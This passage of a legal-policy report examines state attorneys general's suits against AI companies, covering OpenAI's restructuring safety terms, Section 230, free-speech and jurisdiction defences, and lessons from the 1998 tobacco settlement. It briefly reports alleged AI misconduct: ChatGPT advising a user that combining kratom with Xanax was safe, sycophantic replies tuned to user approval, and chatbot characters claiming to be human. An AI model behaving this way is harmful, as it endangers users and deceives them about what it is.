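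The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of important changes to its governance.

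These terms cover more laboratory conduct than any UDAP statute. If OpenAI's directors approved a dangerous test because delay would cost the company money, they would break the rule on safety decisions even if the test went perfectly. An attorney general would not need to find an injured consumer or a misleading advertisement to show a breach.

Enforcing the terms would be harder. Neither document is a court order, so a breach would not be contempt. The attorney general would have to sue, relying on the agreement or on the directors' duties to the charity, and would need board papers or testimony to show what the directors had considered. The terms also let the committee stop a release but do not say when it must. If its members reviewed a dangerous model and honestly decided to allow its release, they would probably have complied.

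The committee's independence is also limited, because most of the Foundation's directors may sit on the company's board. For example, the committee oversaw OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, but it was already responsible for overseeing the company's safety practices when the test took place, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

The attorney general who accepted these terms is also in an awkward position, because a finding that they had failed would reflect on his own decision. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, says Bonta opened his investigation about a year after clearing the restructuring. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reports that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI had already asked him to investigate possible conflicts of interest in an OpenAI contract and to confirm that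 the new structure provided enough oversight. His November suit names the Foundation as a defendant, but its caption cites no charity law.

Even determined enforcement of these terms would cover only OpenAI. Most of its competitors were never charities, so no attorney general could obtain such terms from them in the same way.

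## Section 230, free speech and jurisdiction as defences

Even if its chatbot has hurt people, a company can defeat a state's suit by arguing that Section 230 protects it from liability, that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words, or that the state has sued in the wrong court. Because each state sued OpenAI in its own courts, a defence could succeed in one state and fail in another.

### Who wrote the answer?

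Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, after a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post. Prodigy had exposed itself to liability by removing some offensive comments, while its competitor CompuServe had avoided liability by exercising almost no control over content. So that companies would not be penalised for moderating, Congress provided that no online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" content provider. The statute overrides inconsistent state law, so it limits attorneys general as well as private plaintiffs.

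To use Section 230 as a defence, OpenAI would have to show that ChatGPT is an online service covered by the statute, that a state seeking penalties for ChatGPT's reply to a teenager is treating OpenAI as the publisher of that reply, and that someone other than OpenAI provided the information in it.

The last premise is the weak one, because the statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating information, and no user wrote the reply in which ChatGPT allegedly told Sam Nelson that he could safely combine kratom with Xanax. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that it "will not be a defense" for content that ChatGPT creates, according to Reason. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during a Supreme Court argument, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, though neither remark binds a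 judge.

Reason also raises the best counter-argument, that the chatbot might itself be the other provider because its developer cannot predict every reply. But the statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", and ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI runs. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out that immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

The nearest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. In March 2026 a federal court refused Meta Section 230 protection because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. In a second case that month, *Suddeth*, the defence succeeded because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms amplified ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost, because federal securities law displaced their claims (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

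Section 230 could still protect parts of some conversations. If a chatbot with web search copies a paragraph about fasting from an online forum, OpenAI could fairly say that the forum's user provided it. But if the chatbot turns the paragraph into a meal plan for a girl who has told it her weight, it has added the part that makes the advice dangerous. Courts generally ask whether the company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and in the second case it did.

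AI companies have often relied on more ordinary defences than Section 230. Google's AI tools allegedly invented sexual assault accusations against the activist Robert Starbuck, who sued for libel in Delaware. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. It assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. Judge Adams let the case continue in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). In a private suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These choices suggest that the companies' lawyers do not want to depend on Section 230, though they are not an admission that it is useless.

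### Design, safety claims and other people's posts

Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 protection, since their users write most of what appears on their services. States have avoided this defence by challenging the service's design or the company's own statements. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court issued the most important ruling on this approach in April 2026, in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

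Massachusetts alleged that Meta had built Instagram to make teenagers use it compulsively. The state objected to a feed that never ends, posts that vanish after 24 hours, about forty kinds of notification switched on by default, and a deliberate delay before new posts load, a delay it compared to a slot machine. Meta replied that these features only determine how it publishes other people's posts, and that nobody would scroll through an empty feed.

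The justices unanimously rejected this argument. They held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for the content of what it published. Massachusetts blamed the features regardless of what the posts contained, so Section 230 did not apply. The deception claims survived because Meta itself had told the public that Instagram was safe. The court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

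Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026), attacks the distinction between content and presentation. He regards a newspaper's choices about whether to run a story and whether to put it on the front page as parts of a single decision to publish. If plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing only over presentation, he argues, they will all do so. This objection is strong when the harm comes from the posts, but weaker for a notification that wakes a child at 2 a.m., because that harm doesn't depend on who posted what.

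The Massachusetts reasoning helps with only some of the claims against OpenAI. A complaint that ChatGPT remembers users by default to keep them talking resembles the complaint about endless scrolling. A complaint that ChatGPT explained how to combine two drugs is entirely about content, so the state would have to win the argument over who wrote it. Sycophancy falls between the two because it is a general tendency that appears only in particular replies.

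Section 230 can sometimes protect a company's claims about safety too. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit alleging that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe when scam apps were common there, though the plaintiffs may try again (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). That suit depended on how well Google policed other companies' apps. OpenAI's assurances are mostly about how its own product behaves, so the ruling should not help it much.

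Courts also disagree about when a company can appeal. A Massachusetts court let Meta appeal before trial, because immunity from suit is worth little once the trial is over. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that Meta had to wait. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, reports that the ruling let about 2,400 suits proceed without a decision on how far Section 230 reaches. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will now have to pay for long lawsuits that the statute should have ended early. OpenAI can afford those costs, but a small chatbot company might avoid them by settling a case it would have won.

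### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and a state court enforcing a consumer law counts as the government. A company would argue that a chatbot's words are speech, that a penalty for harmful words punishes their content, and that the state cannot meet the strict test courts apply to such penalties.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on the first of these premises. In this private suit, a Florida judge allowed a deception claim over characters that said they were human. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company compared its characters to the ones that players talk to in video games, which the First Amendment protects.

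Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". But she ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, according to an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could decide whether the output was speech.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) stresses that people now use AI to communicate and find information. If the First Amendment did not cover AI output at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. That is a good reason to expect higher courts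 to protect at least some output, and Conway's wording does not rule this out.

It is unclear whose speech courts would be protecting if they applied the First Amendment to an AI model's output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority said that selecting and arranging other people's posts is itself expression. It did not decide whether that holds for a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, and it sent both cases back to the lower courts. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes any expressive choice when it leaves decisions about posts to a large language model.

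In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive feeds and described personalised feeds for minors as a "mirror" of their own interests, according to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026). A state could say the same of a chatbot that has learned from users' approval to tell each of them what they want to hear. OpenAI could answer that its published guidelines set out how the model should behave and express the company's own views about good answers.

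That answer would damage OpenAI's Section 230 defence. The more OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's replies, the stronger its claim to be the speaker, but the harder it is to argue that someone else provided the information. A company may plead inconsistent defences, but it would do better to rely on its users' right to receive information, which does not depend on who wrote the information.

### Punishing words and requiring them

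Even if a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a state can regulate some of its features without regard to what it writes, such as by requiring age checks, break reminders or limits on memory. A judge would probably apply a more forgiving test to those rules. Penalties for encouraging delusions or giving reckless medical advice depend on what the chatbot says, so they may have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a restriction no broader than that purpose requires.

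A law does not automatically survive strict scrutiny because it aims to protect children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court was not persuaded by studies that showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression. Much of the research on chatbots and loneliness has the same weakness, so a state would struggle to defend restrictions on flattery or warmth.

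Orders to publish something raise different problems. Since *Zauderer* (1985), states have been able to make advertisers include factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement helps prevent deception and is not too burdensome. A warning that ChatGPT can give false medical advice should pass this test. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because the law made them take positions on contested subjects.

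A requirement to publish test results could fall on either side of that line. "The model gave a suicide method in 14 of 10,000 test conversations" is a statement of fact, while "The model is emotionally manipulative" is an opinion, and OpenAI could object to being required to publish it about itself. Deciding what counts as a suicide method also takes some judgement, but a state can limit the argument by specifying the test and asking only for the result.

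### Why false advertising is the safest ground

The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, so OpenAI would have no free-speech defence if it told parents that it had tested ChatGPT for teenagers when it had not. Section 230 would not protect it either, because the statement would be its own. OpenAI could still argue that a phrase like "safe by default" is puffery or opinion, and the Washington thrift-shop ruling shows that free-speech arguments sometimes defeat deception claims. But these defences depend on the particular statement, and a state can choose which statements to sue over.

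The drawback of a false advertising claim is that the natural remedy also concerns the company's statements. OpenAI could comply with an order against false advertising by withdrawing the advertisement, without changing ChatGPT. States that want to change the model's behaviour must also bring the riskier claims.

### Which court can hear the case

The Constitution's guarantee of due process allows a state's courts to hear a case against an out-of-state company only if the company has deliberately dealt with that state and the claim relates to those dealings. Vermont sued Meta in 2023 over Instagram's effects on teenagers. Meta invoked this rule, arguing that it had designed Instagram elsewhere, for everyone, and had aimed nothing at Vermont in particular.

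Vermont's Supreme Court rejected the argument in August 2025. Justice Carroll wrote that Meta had purposefully entered the state's social media and advertising market. Although the state had not alleged that Meta aimed its safety statements at Vermonters, the company could "fairly expect" them to rely on those statements (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Hits Setback as Vermont Court Says Addiction Case Can Go On*, 2025). Iowa and 46 other states and commonwealths supported Vermont.

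Meta (2026) then told the US Supreme Court that Vermont's judges had relied on its general "business model" and ignored the requirement that its conduct be directed at the state. The State of Vermont replied in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that Meta had made contracts with Vermonters, studied the personal data of the state's teenagers, and used it to increase their time on Instagram. On May 26, the justices refused to hear the appeal (Fortune, 2026). Vermont was free to continue, but the refusal was not a ruling on jurisdiction, and the Vermont court had acknowledged that the Supreme Court had not fully settled the question.

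On these facts, OpenAI would have trouble avoiding jurisdiction in a state where it has many users, because it signs them up, sells some of them subscriptions and stores their conversations. Sam Altman has a stronger jurisdictional defence, because a court needs a connection between the state and his own conduct, not just the company's. Iowa's separate count on OpenAI's testing of agents is also more vulnerable to a jurisdictional challenge than its claims about ChatGPT, unless the state can connect the testing to Iowa.

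Companies also try to move these cases to federal court, where they may hope to find jurors less sympathetic to the state and to combine scattered suits. To move a case, they usually need a federal claim or a dispute between citizens of different states. A state is not a citizen of any state, so its suits do not meet the second condition, and a federal defence such as Section 230 does not turn a state-law claim into a federal one. Congress also lets defendants move "mass actions", but in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014) the Supreme Court held that a state suing for its residents' losses had not brought one.

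As an exception, federal courts can hear state claims that depend on a substantial question of federal law. Florida had disclaimed any federal claim, and its case went back to state court. OpenAI could still ask the US Supreme Court to review a state high court's decision on Section 230 or free speech.

### Fighting a demand for documents

A company may prefer to fight earlier, when an attorney general first demands its records. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, New Jersey had demanded donor information from a religious group that counsels pregnant women against abortion. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the group could bring its case in federal court because the demand itself could deter donors (King & Spalding, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026). The Court rejected the state's argument that the group had suffered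 no injury because no court had yet ordered it to comply.

The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was valid. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* warns that recipients still need evidence of concrete harm or of an overly broad demand. OpenAI's test results don't identify donors, so the company might have a stronger objection to Alabama's demand for the name of every employee who raised a safety concern. It could argue that staff will stop raising concerns if their names are disclosed. A judge could answer that complaining to an employer is not much like donating to a cause, and could limit who sees the names.

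Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, won a more direct challenge. In 2023 it reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, was placing advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Ken Paxton of Texas then demanded the watchdog's records under the state's consumer-protection law. A federal judge blocked the demand because it was probably retaliation for the reporting, and an appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the decision in May 2025. The judge also blocked a similar demand from Missouri.

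OpenAI could try to use this precedent against Paxton, since Musk competes with OpenAI and supported Paxton's Senate campaign. To succeed, it would have to show that Texas was punishing it for expressing a view. Helping a supporter's business would be a serious abuse of office, but it would not in itself be retaliation for speech. A state investigating the deaths of named teenagers also has a much more obvious reason to ask for documents than Texas had with Media Matters.

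### An order about self-harm

Suppose a state wins at trial and the judge orders OpenAI to ensure that ChatGPT does not give minors instructions for self-harm. Section 230 would barely affect the order, except where ChatGPT only repeats someone else's web page. Jurisdiction should not block the order either, provided the order covers minors in that state. The First Amendment is the greatest threat to the order, because the order restricts speech based on its content.

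The Minnesota Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). A nurse had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide because they covered too much protected speech. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide, which can include speech that gives a particular person the means to do it. By that reasoning, an order that bars an AI model from giving suicide instructions is much more likely to survive a free speech challenge than one that bars it from discussing suicide, sympathising with a suicidal teenager or depicting suicide in a story.

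Limiting the order to minors also helps, but only if OpenAI can tell who is a minor. If it has to guess, it may refuse adults too, including a nurse asking about overdoses. The judge could reduce this problem by applying the order only to users whom OpenAI knows or has good reason to believe are under 18. The order would also have to define "instructions" clearly enough for OpenAI to know what would put it in contempt.

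A narrow order of this kind would probably survive. Preventing children's deaths is as compelling a purpose as a state can have, and a step-by-step method addressed to one distressed child contributes little to public debate. However, no appellate ruling on chatbots yet supports that conclusion. In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all. That request is far more vulnerable, because granting it would also cut minors off from help with algebra and history.

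### What a company can waive

The same term raises far fewer problems in a consent judgment. A company can give up its objection to a state's jurisdiction, its Section 230 defence and its own free-speech claims, and Meta's August 2026 settlement includes a waiver of legal challenges. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court said that a federal consent decree may provide broader relief than the judge could have ordered after a trial, because its force comes partly from the parties' agreement. State courts apply their own rules, but they also enter judgments containing terms that were never litigated.

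OpenAI cannot waive its users' rights in the same way. Users have no constitutional right to make a private company answer a question, so OpenAI could decide on its own to refuse self-harm requests. The difficulty arises when the refusal results from state pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce a company into suppressing other people's speech. Adults who lost access to lawful information through a broad settlement could try to sue on that basis. They would have a weak case against a term that covered only instructions for minors.

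A waiver also does not show that the defence was weak. A company facing possible penalties of billions of dollars might give up a free-speech argument that it had a fair chance of winning. If the state later sued another AI company over the same behaviour, that company could still raise the argument, and the judge would have no ruling from the first case to follow.

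## The tobacco settlement of 1998

The best-known rules that state attorneys general have made by settlement govern cigarettes. Lester and Cork's *A Complex Achievement* calls the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 the largest legal settlement in US history. The agreement followed four and a half years of lawsuits. People who want a national settlement with AI companies often have something like it in mind.

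### From Mississippi to 46 states

Smokers had sued cigarette companies for decades and almost always lost, usually because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the companies to recover what the state had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could not say that it had accepted the risk of smoking.

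Treating smokers cost the country more than $50 billion in 1993, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). The companies reasonably replied that smokers pay cigarette taxes and often die before they can collect much in pensions or nursing care. The states settled before any jury ruled on this argument.

Other states added claims about deception. Massachusetts sued in 1995 to recover its costs, stop misleading marketing and make the companies disclose their research, as the Massachusetts Attorney General's *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement* recounts. By 1998 more than 40 states had sued, many under consumer-protection or antitrust laws, and some also alleged a public nuisance.

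Internal documents made the deception claims much stronger because they contradicted what the cigarette companies had said in public for years. A paralegal leaked papers from Brown & Williamson, including a 1963 memo in which the company's own lawyer called nicotine addictive. Liggett, a smaller company, broke with the other companies by settling with a group of states, and gave them records of what the industry's lawyers had discussed.

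In June 1997 the attorneys general and the companies agreed on a national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. The deal needed an act of Congress because it would have confirmed the Food and Drug Administration's power over nicotine and limited private lawsuits. Senators raised the price in their bill to more than $500 billion, the companies withdrew their support, and the bill failed in June 1998. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* describes the agreement the states signed five months later as a "much watered-down" version.

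On November 23, 1998, 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed a settlement with the four largest tobacco companies. The other four states, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, had already settled on their own.

### What the companies agreed to

R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), a signatory's online copy of the text, is 167 pages long, and much of it is about money. Before adjustments, the annual payments rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion in 2018, and they have no end date. In return, the states gave up their claims over the companies' past conduct and future claims for money over the use of cigarettes, including the cost of treating people who had not yet fallen ill.

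The companies promised not to target anyone under 18. They gave up billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, branded clothing, paid appearances in films, and cartoons. The agreement's definition of cartoons includes Joe Camel, the character that advertised Camel cigarettes. The companies could hand out free samples only in places closed to minors. Until a company's existing billboard lease ran out, the state could use the space for anti-smoking advertisements at the company's expense.

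Almost none of the settlement's terms concern the cigarette itself. The companies agreed not to sell packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes until the end of 2001, because small packs are cheap enough for children to buy, but they did not have to change the nicotine, the additives or the smoke.

The agreement also closed three industry bodies: the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied, and the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which funded science. The companies may not revive the Council in any form or agree with one another to suppress research on smoking and health, but the agreement doesn't require them to do any research.

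The tobacco companies had to put the documents they had produced in the states' lawsuits on public websites, with a searchable index, and keep adding documents from new cases until 2010. They could hold back trade secrets and lawyers' confidential advice. An archive at the University of California, San Francisco now holds more than 19 million industry documents, many of them public because of this and later settlements.

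The tobacco companies paid for a new foundation, now called Truth Initiative, to discourage young people from smoking. It was due $25 million a year for ten years, plus $1.45 billion by 2003 for public education, before adjustments. It may not lobby or use the education money for the "vilification" of any person or company, so the companies limited how their money could be used to criticise them.

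### How the cost spread across the industry

The companies divide each year's payment according to how many cigarettes they ship. In 1997, the agreement's base year, the four companies shipped 475.656 billion cigarettes, or about 23.8 billion packs. At that volume, a $9 billion payment comes to about 38 cents a pack, ignoring inflation and some smaller adjustments. If shipments fall by half, the payment falls by 49%, so the charge per pack hardly changes.

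A charge on every pack works like a tax. All four companies owed it, so each could raise its prices without losing many customers to the others. A fixed fine would mostly have come out of their profits.

Companies that had not signed the agreement owed nothing under it, so they could undercut the signatories by 38 cents a pack. The agreement therefore included a model law for state legislatures to pass. The law requires a cigarette maker that stays out to put a set amount per cigarette into an escrow account, as security in case the state later sues it. From 2007 that amount was also about 38 cents a pack.

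| Invented company | Packs sold a year | Charge per pack | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory | 1 billion | 38 cents | $378 million |
| Outsider, state without the model law | 100 million | none | none |
| Outsider, state with the model law | 100 million | 38 cents | $38 million, locked away |

The outsider earns interest on its deposit, and after 25 years it gets back whatever the state has not won from it. The original law also let the outsider reclaim anything above the state's share of what it would have paid nationally as a signatory. If it sold all 100 million packs in a state entitled to 2% of the national payments, it could recover about 98% of its $38 million. States later amended their laws to close this gap.

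Legislatures had a strong reason to pass the model law. If the tobacco companies that signed the settlement lost more than two percentage points of market share, and an economics firm found that the settlement had contributed significantly to the loss, the states' payments could fall by 3% for each further point. A state that had passed the law and diligently enforced it was exempt, and the states that had not absorbed its part of the cut.

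Suppose the signatories lost seven points of market share in a year when the states were due $8 billion. Five of those points would count, and at 3% each they would cut the payment by 15%, or $1.2 billion. A state due $100 million would lose all of it if it were the only state without the law. All 46 states passed a version of the law.

Small tobacco companies had a reason to sign quickly. Those that joined within 60 days owed nothing unless they grew well beyond their existing market share, while those that joined later paid on everything they sold. Meta's 2026 settlement addresses the same problem of rivals that don't join by making some payments depend on what its competitors do.

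### What happened to smoking

In the first few years after the settlement, the companies raised prices by more than a dollar a pack, over twice the settlement's cost per pack. *Public Policy and Market Competition* could not rule out collusion, though that is far from proving it.

The higher prices reduced smoking. *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) used national data from 1990 to 2002 and found that the settlements worked mainly by making cigarettes more expensive. *The Effects of Increases in Cigarette Prices on Cigarette Consumption Among Smokers* (2015) found that smokers over 50 barely responded to the new prices, but younger smokers did. The USDA Economic Research Service (2003) noted that consumption fell less than expected and had already been declining for years for other reasons.

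Teenage smoking had been rising, but in a regular federal survey the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003. The timing is consistent with an effect of the settlement, but other policies changed too. State cigarette taxes rose by nearly 90% on average between 1998 and 2002. States also banned smoking in more places and checked more often whether shops were selling to children. *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* estimated that raising shops' compliance by 25 percentage points deterred teenagers about as much as adding $2 to the price.

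Taxes are hard to treat as a wholly separate cause, since the lawsuits helped to raise them. *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan, 2006) compared states over time and concluded that the litigation had pushed taxes up. An earlier version, *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, used beer taxes as a comparison and estimated the effect at about ten cents a pack. It attributed the increase to the suits' weakening of the industry's political influence. If so, part of the settlement's benefit came from tax increases that legislatures passed.

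The settlement's marketing limits probably reduced smoking less than the higher prices did. FTC figures show that the companies' spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch 2009) found that most of the increase went on price discounts. The companies had lost their billboards, but the discounts made cigarettes cheaper, which worked against the settlement's most useful effect, higher prices. Fewer children saw Joe Camel, which may also have mattered, but that effect is difficult to measure separately.

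### Where the money went

The agreement does not require states to spend any of the money on reducing smoking. It forbids the companies to lobby for spending the money on unrelated things, but it does not stop legislators from spending the money that way.

The states will collect $7 billion from tobacco settlements and $14.7 billion from tobacco taxes in the 2026 fiscal year. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* reports that they will spend $728.6 million on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit. Federal health officials recommend $3.3 billion. The planned spending equals 3.4% of the revenue, or about 10% of the settlement money alone. States spent slightly more in 2002, even before adjusting for inflation. Kentucky received $94.4 million in settlement money this year and set none of it aside for tobacco prevention,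 according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*.

This was a waste, because the programmes seem to work. Washington State raised spending on tobacco control from 19 cents a person in 2000 to $4.81 in 2005. Between 2001 and 2005 its adult smoking rate fell from 22.5% to 17.6%, while the national rate fell from 22.7% to 20.9%, according to *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State*. Washington also raised its cigarette tax sharply in that period, so the decline was not all due to the programme.

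### National rules without a legislature

Critics of the settlement call it regulation by litigation. Attorneys general and four companies negotiated in private, and their agreement led to national marketing rules and a charge on nearly every pack of cigarettes. If Congress had done this, it would have held hearings and a public vote. Viscusi and Hersch say the settlement "sidestepped the usual procedures" for imposing taxes and making regulations.

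Smokers, who paid for the settlement, had no part in negotiating it either. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the agreement a collusive deal that was "bilking millions of smokers", and asked Congress to abolish it. There is evidence for the financial part of this charge. Evans, Ringel and Stech estimated that for every dollar the government raises in cigarette taxes, the companies lose only eight cents in pre-tax profit, because smokers pay the rest. They also found that tobacco shares rose strongly on news that a settlement was getting closer.

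Cigarette wholesalers sued the companies over this complaint, alleging that they had violated antitrust law. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that the wholesalers had described a violation but rejected the case, because it regarded settling with a state as petitioning the government, which the Constitution protects.

The settlement also removed tobacco billboards across the country, which legislation might not have been able to do. The companies had agreed to take them down, and had already done so when the US Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules against outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds in 2001. People who want fewer children to smoke will be glad of this, but a state's power to obtain by threatening a huge lawsuit what it could not lawfully enact deserves suspicion.

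The states' best reply is that legislatures had already had ample opportunity to act. Luff (2015) points out that before the 1990s they had imposed only modest limits on tobacco advertising. Congress had exempted tobacco from several health laws while subsidising the farmers who grew it. When the 1997 deal came before Congress, it passed nothing. The settlement left Congress free to legislate, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco.

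The states can add that voters elect most attorneys general, that judges approved the agreement state by state, and that legislatures passed the model law themselves. The last point is weaker than it looks, because legislators stood to lose most of the money by voting no and so were not considering the law purely on its merits. The North Dakota Legislature's *Bill/Resolution No. HB 1153* (1999) records a committee hearing at which a legislator asked whether passing the law would guarantee the state at least 35% of its payments.

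The objection is strongest against the payments and the model law, which affected smokers and small companies that had not agreed to the settlement. It is much weaker against the marketing limits, which bound only the companies that had signed.

### Lawyers with a share

Many states could not afford to fight the cigarette industry, so they hired private firms for a contingent fee, paid only if the state won money. R.J. Reynolds' copy of the agreement lists these firms. One South Carolina firm, Ness Motley, represented at least 16 states and territories, while California, Virginia and several others used no outside lawyers. The companies agreed to pay the lawyers separately, and arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to those who had worked for Florida, Mississippi and Texas alone.

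Contingent fees let a small office sue a rich company without risking taxpayers' money, because the outside lawyers go unpaid for years of work if the case fails. But the fees reward lawyers for the money they recover, not for changes in the company's conduct. Suppose a firm is due 10% of what an AI company pays. It earns $50 million from a $500 million settlement with no conditions, and $10 million from a $100 million settlement that makes the company fix how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers. The second settlement may be much better for the public. An attorney general who keeps control of the negotiations can still choose it, but will be relying on advice from lawyers who would earn $40 million less if it were chosen.

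Iowa has proposed this arrangement for investigating and possibly suing OpenAI. On April 29, 2026, more than five months before the state sued, its chief deputy attorney general asked the Executive Council, a group of senior state officials, for permission to hire the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for a contingent fee. The Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) argues that the claims are new and complicated, that no court has yet ruled on similar ones, and that the work will need many experts and depositions. It also says that choosing a firm through a procurement process "is not feasible", without explaining why.

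Such requests are routine in Iowa. The Iowa Attorney General's *Official Notices* lists contingent-fee contracts for cases involving Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox, and for the tobacco settlement itself. State law limits these fees, but in 2025 the office asked to waive the limits for another firm (*Request to retain special counsel and waive contingency-fee limits*, 2025). Publishing the requests and contracts is a safeguard because outsiders can at least see what the lawyers stand to gain. A state could do better by paying outside lawyers partly by the hour, or by letting a judge set a fee that rewards them for securing changes to the product.

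### When the state needs the defendant to prosper

The tobacco payments also gave the states a financial stake in cigarette sales, because the payments fall when people smoke less. Some states spent the money in advance. Washington sold 29.2% of its future payments to a public body, the Tobacco Settlement Authority, in 2002, and New York raised $4.2 billion for its general budget by issuing bonds against its share.

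This dependence soon affected how attorneys general behaved. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a judgment for smokers. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Dozens of attorneys general, many from offices that had been suing the company five years earlier, asked the court for a smaller bond.

The states, however, already depended on revenue from smoking. Cigarette taxes bring in about twice as much as the settlements do, and states kept raising them even though higher taxes reduce sales. The conflict of interest comes mainly from payments that continue for decades and depend on the defendant's future revenue. A fixed sum paid over a few years would create much less of a conflict.

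### What carries over to AI

The most useful term to copy is the requirement to publish internal documents. OpenAI's records would help researchers, parents and other states, whatever else a settlement contained. An AI settlement would need wider exceptions than the tobacco one, because the files would include users' private conversations and, in some cases, instructions for getting a model to do something dangerous.

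The charge on each pack did the most good, but a similar charge would work badly for AI. No amount of smoking is safe and smokers get little from it except relief from craving, so almost anything that reduces sales improves health. A charge on each conversation with ChatGPT would discourage a student who wants help with algebra as much as one asking about overdoses. States would do better to make the company pay for specific failures.

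The tobacco agreement is also a poor guide to writing rules for a model's behaviour, since it left the product almost untouched. Its rules could be permanent because cigarettes change so little. But it defined a cigarette as something that contains tobacco, which left out most e-cigarettes because they heat a nicotine liquid instead. When teenagers took up vaping, attorneys general had to bring new lawsuits against the e-cigarette company Juul. AI companies replace their main models every few months, so a definition based on one model could be out of date before a judge approved it.

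States should be wary of giving up future claims. In 1998 they knew roughly what cigarettes would do to people over the next 25 years, but nobody knows what future AI models will do to them. A state that released OpenAI from claims over all later versions of ChatGPT could give up far more than it received.

States would also find it harder to stop AI customers moving to companies outside the deal. The four tobacco companies sold about 98% of the country's cigarettes, and states could count other companies' cigarettes by the tax stamps on the packs. OpenAI has a much smaller share of its market, and anyone with a good enough computer can download a free model and run it at home, where no state can count the conversations.

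## The opioid cases and public nuisance

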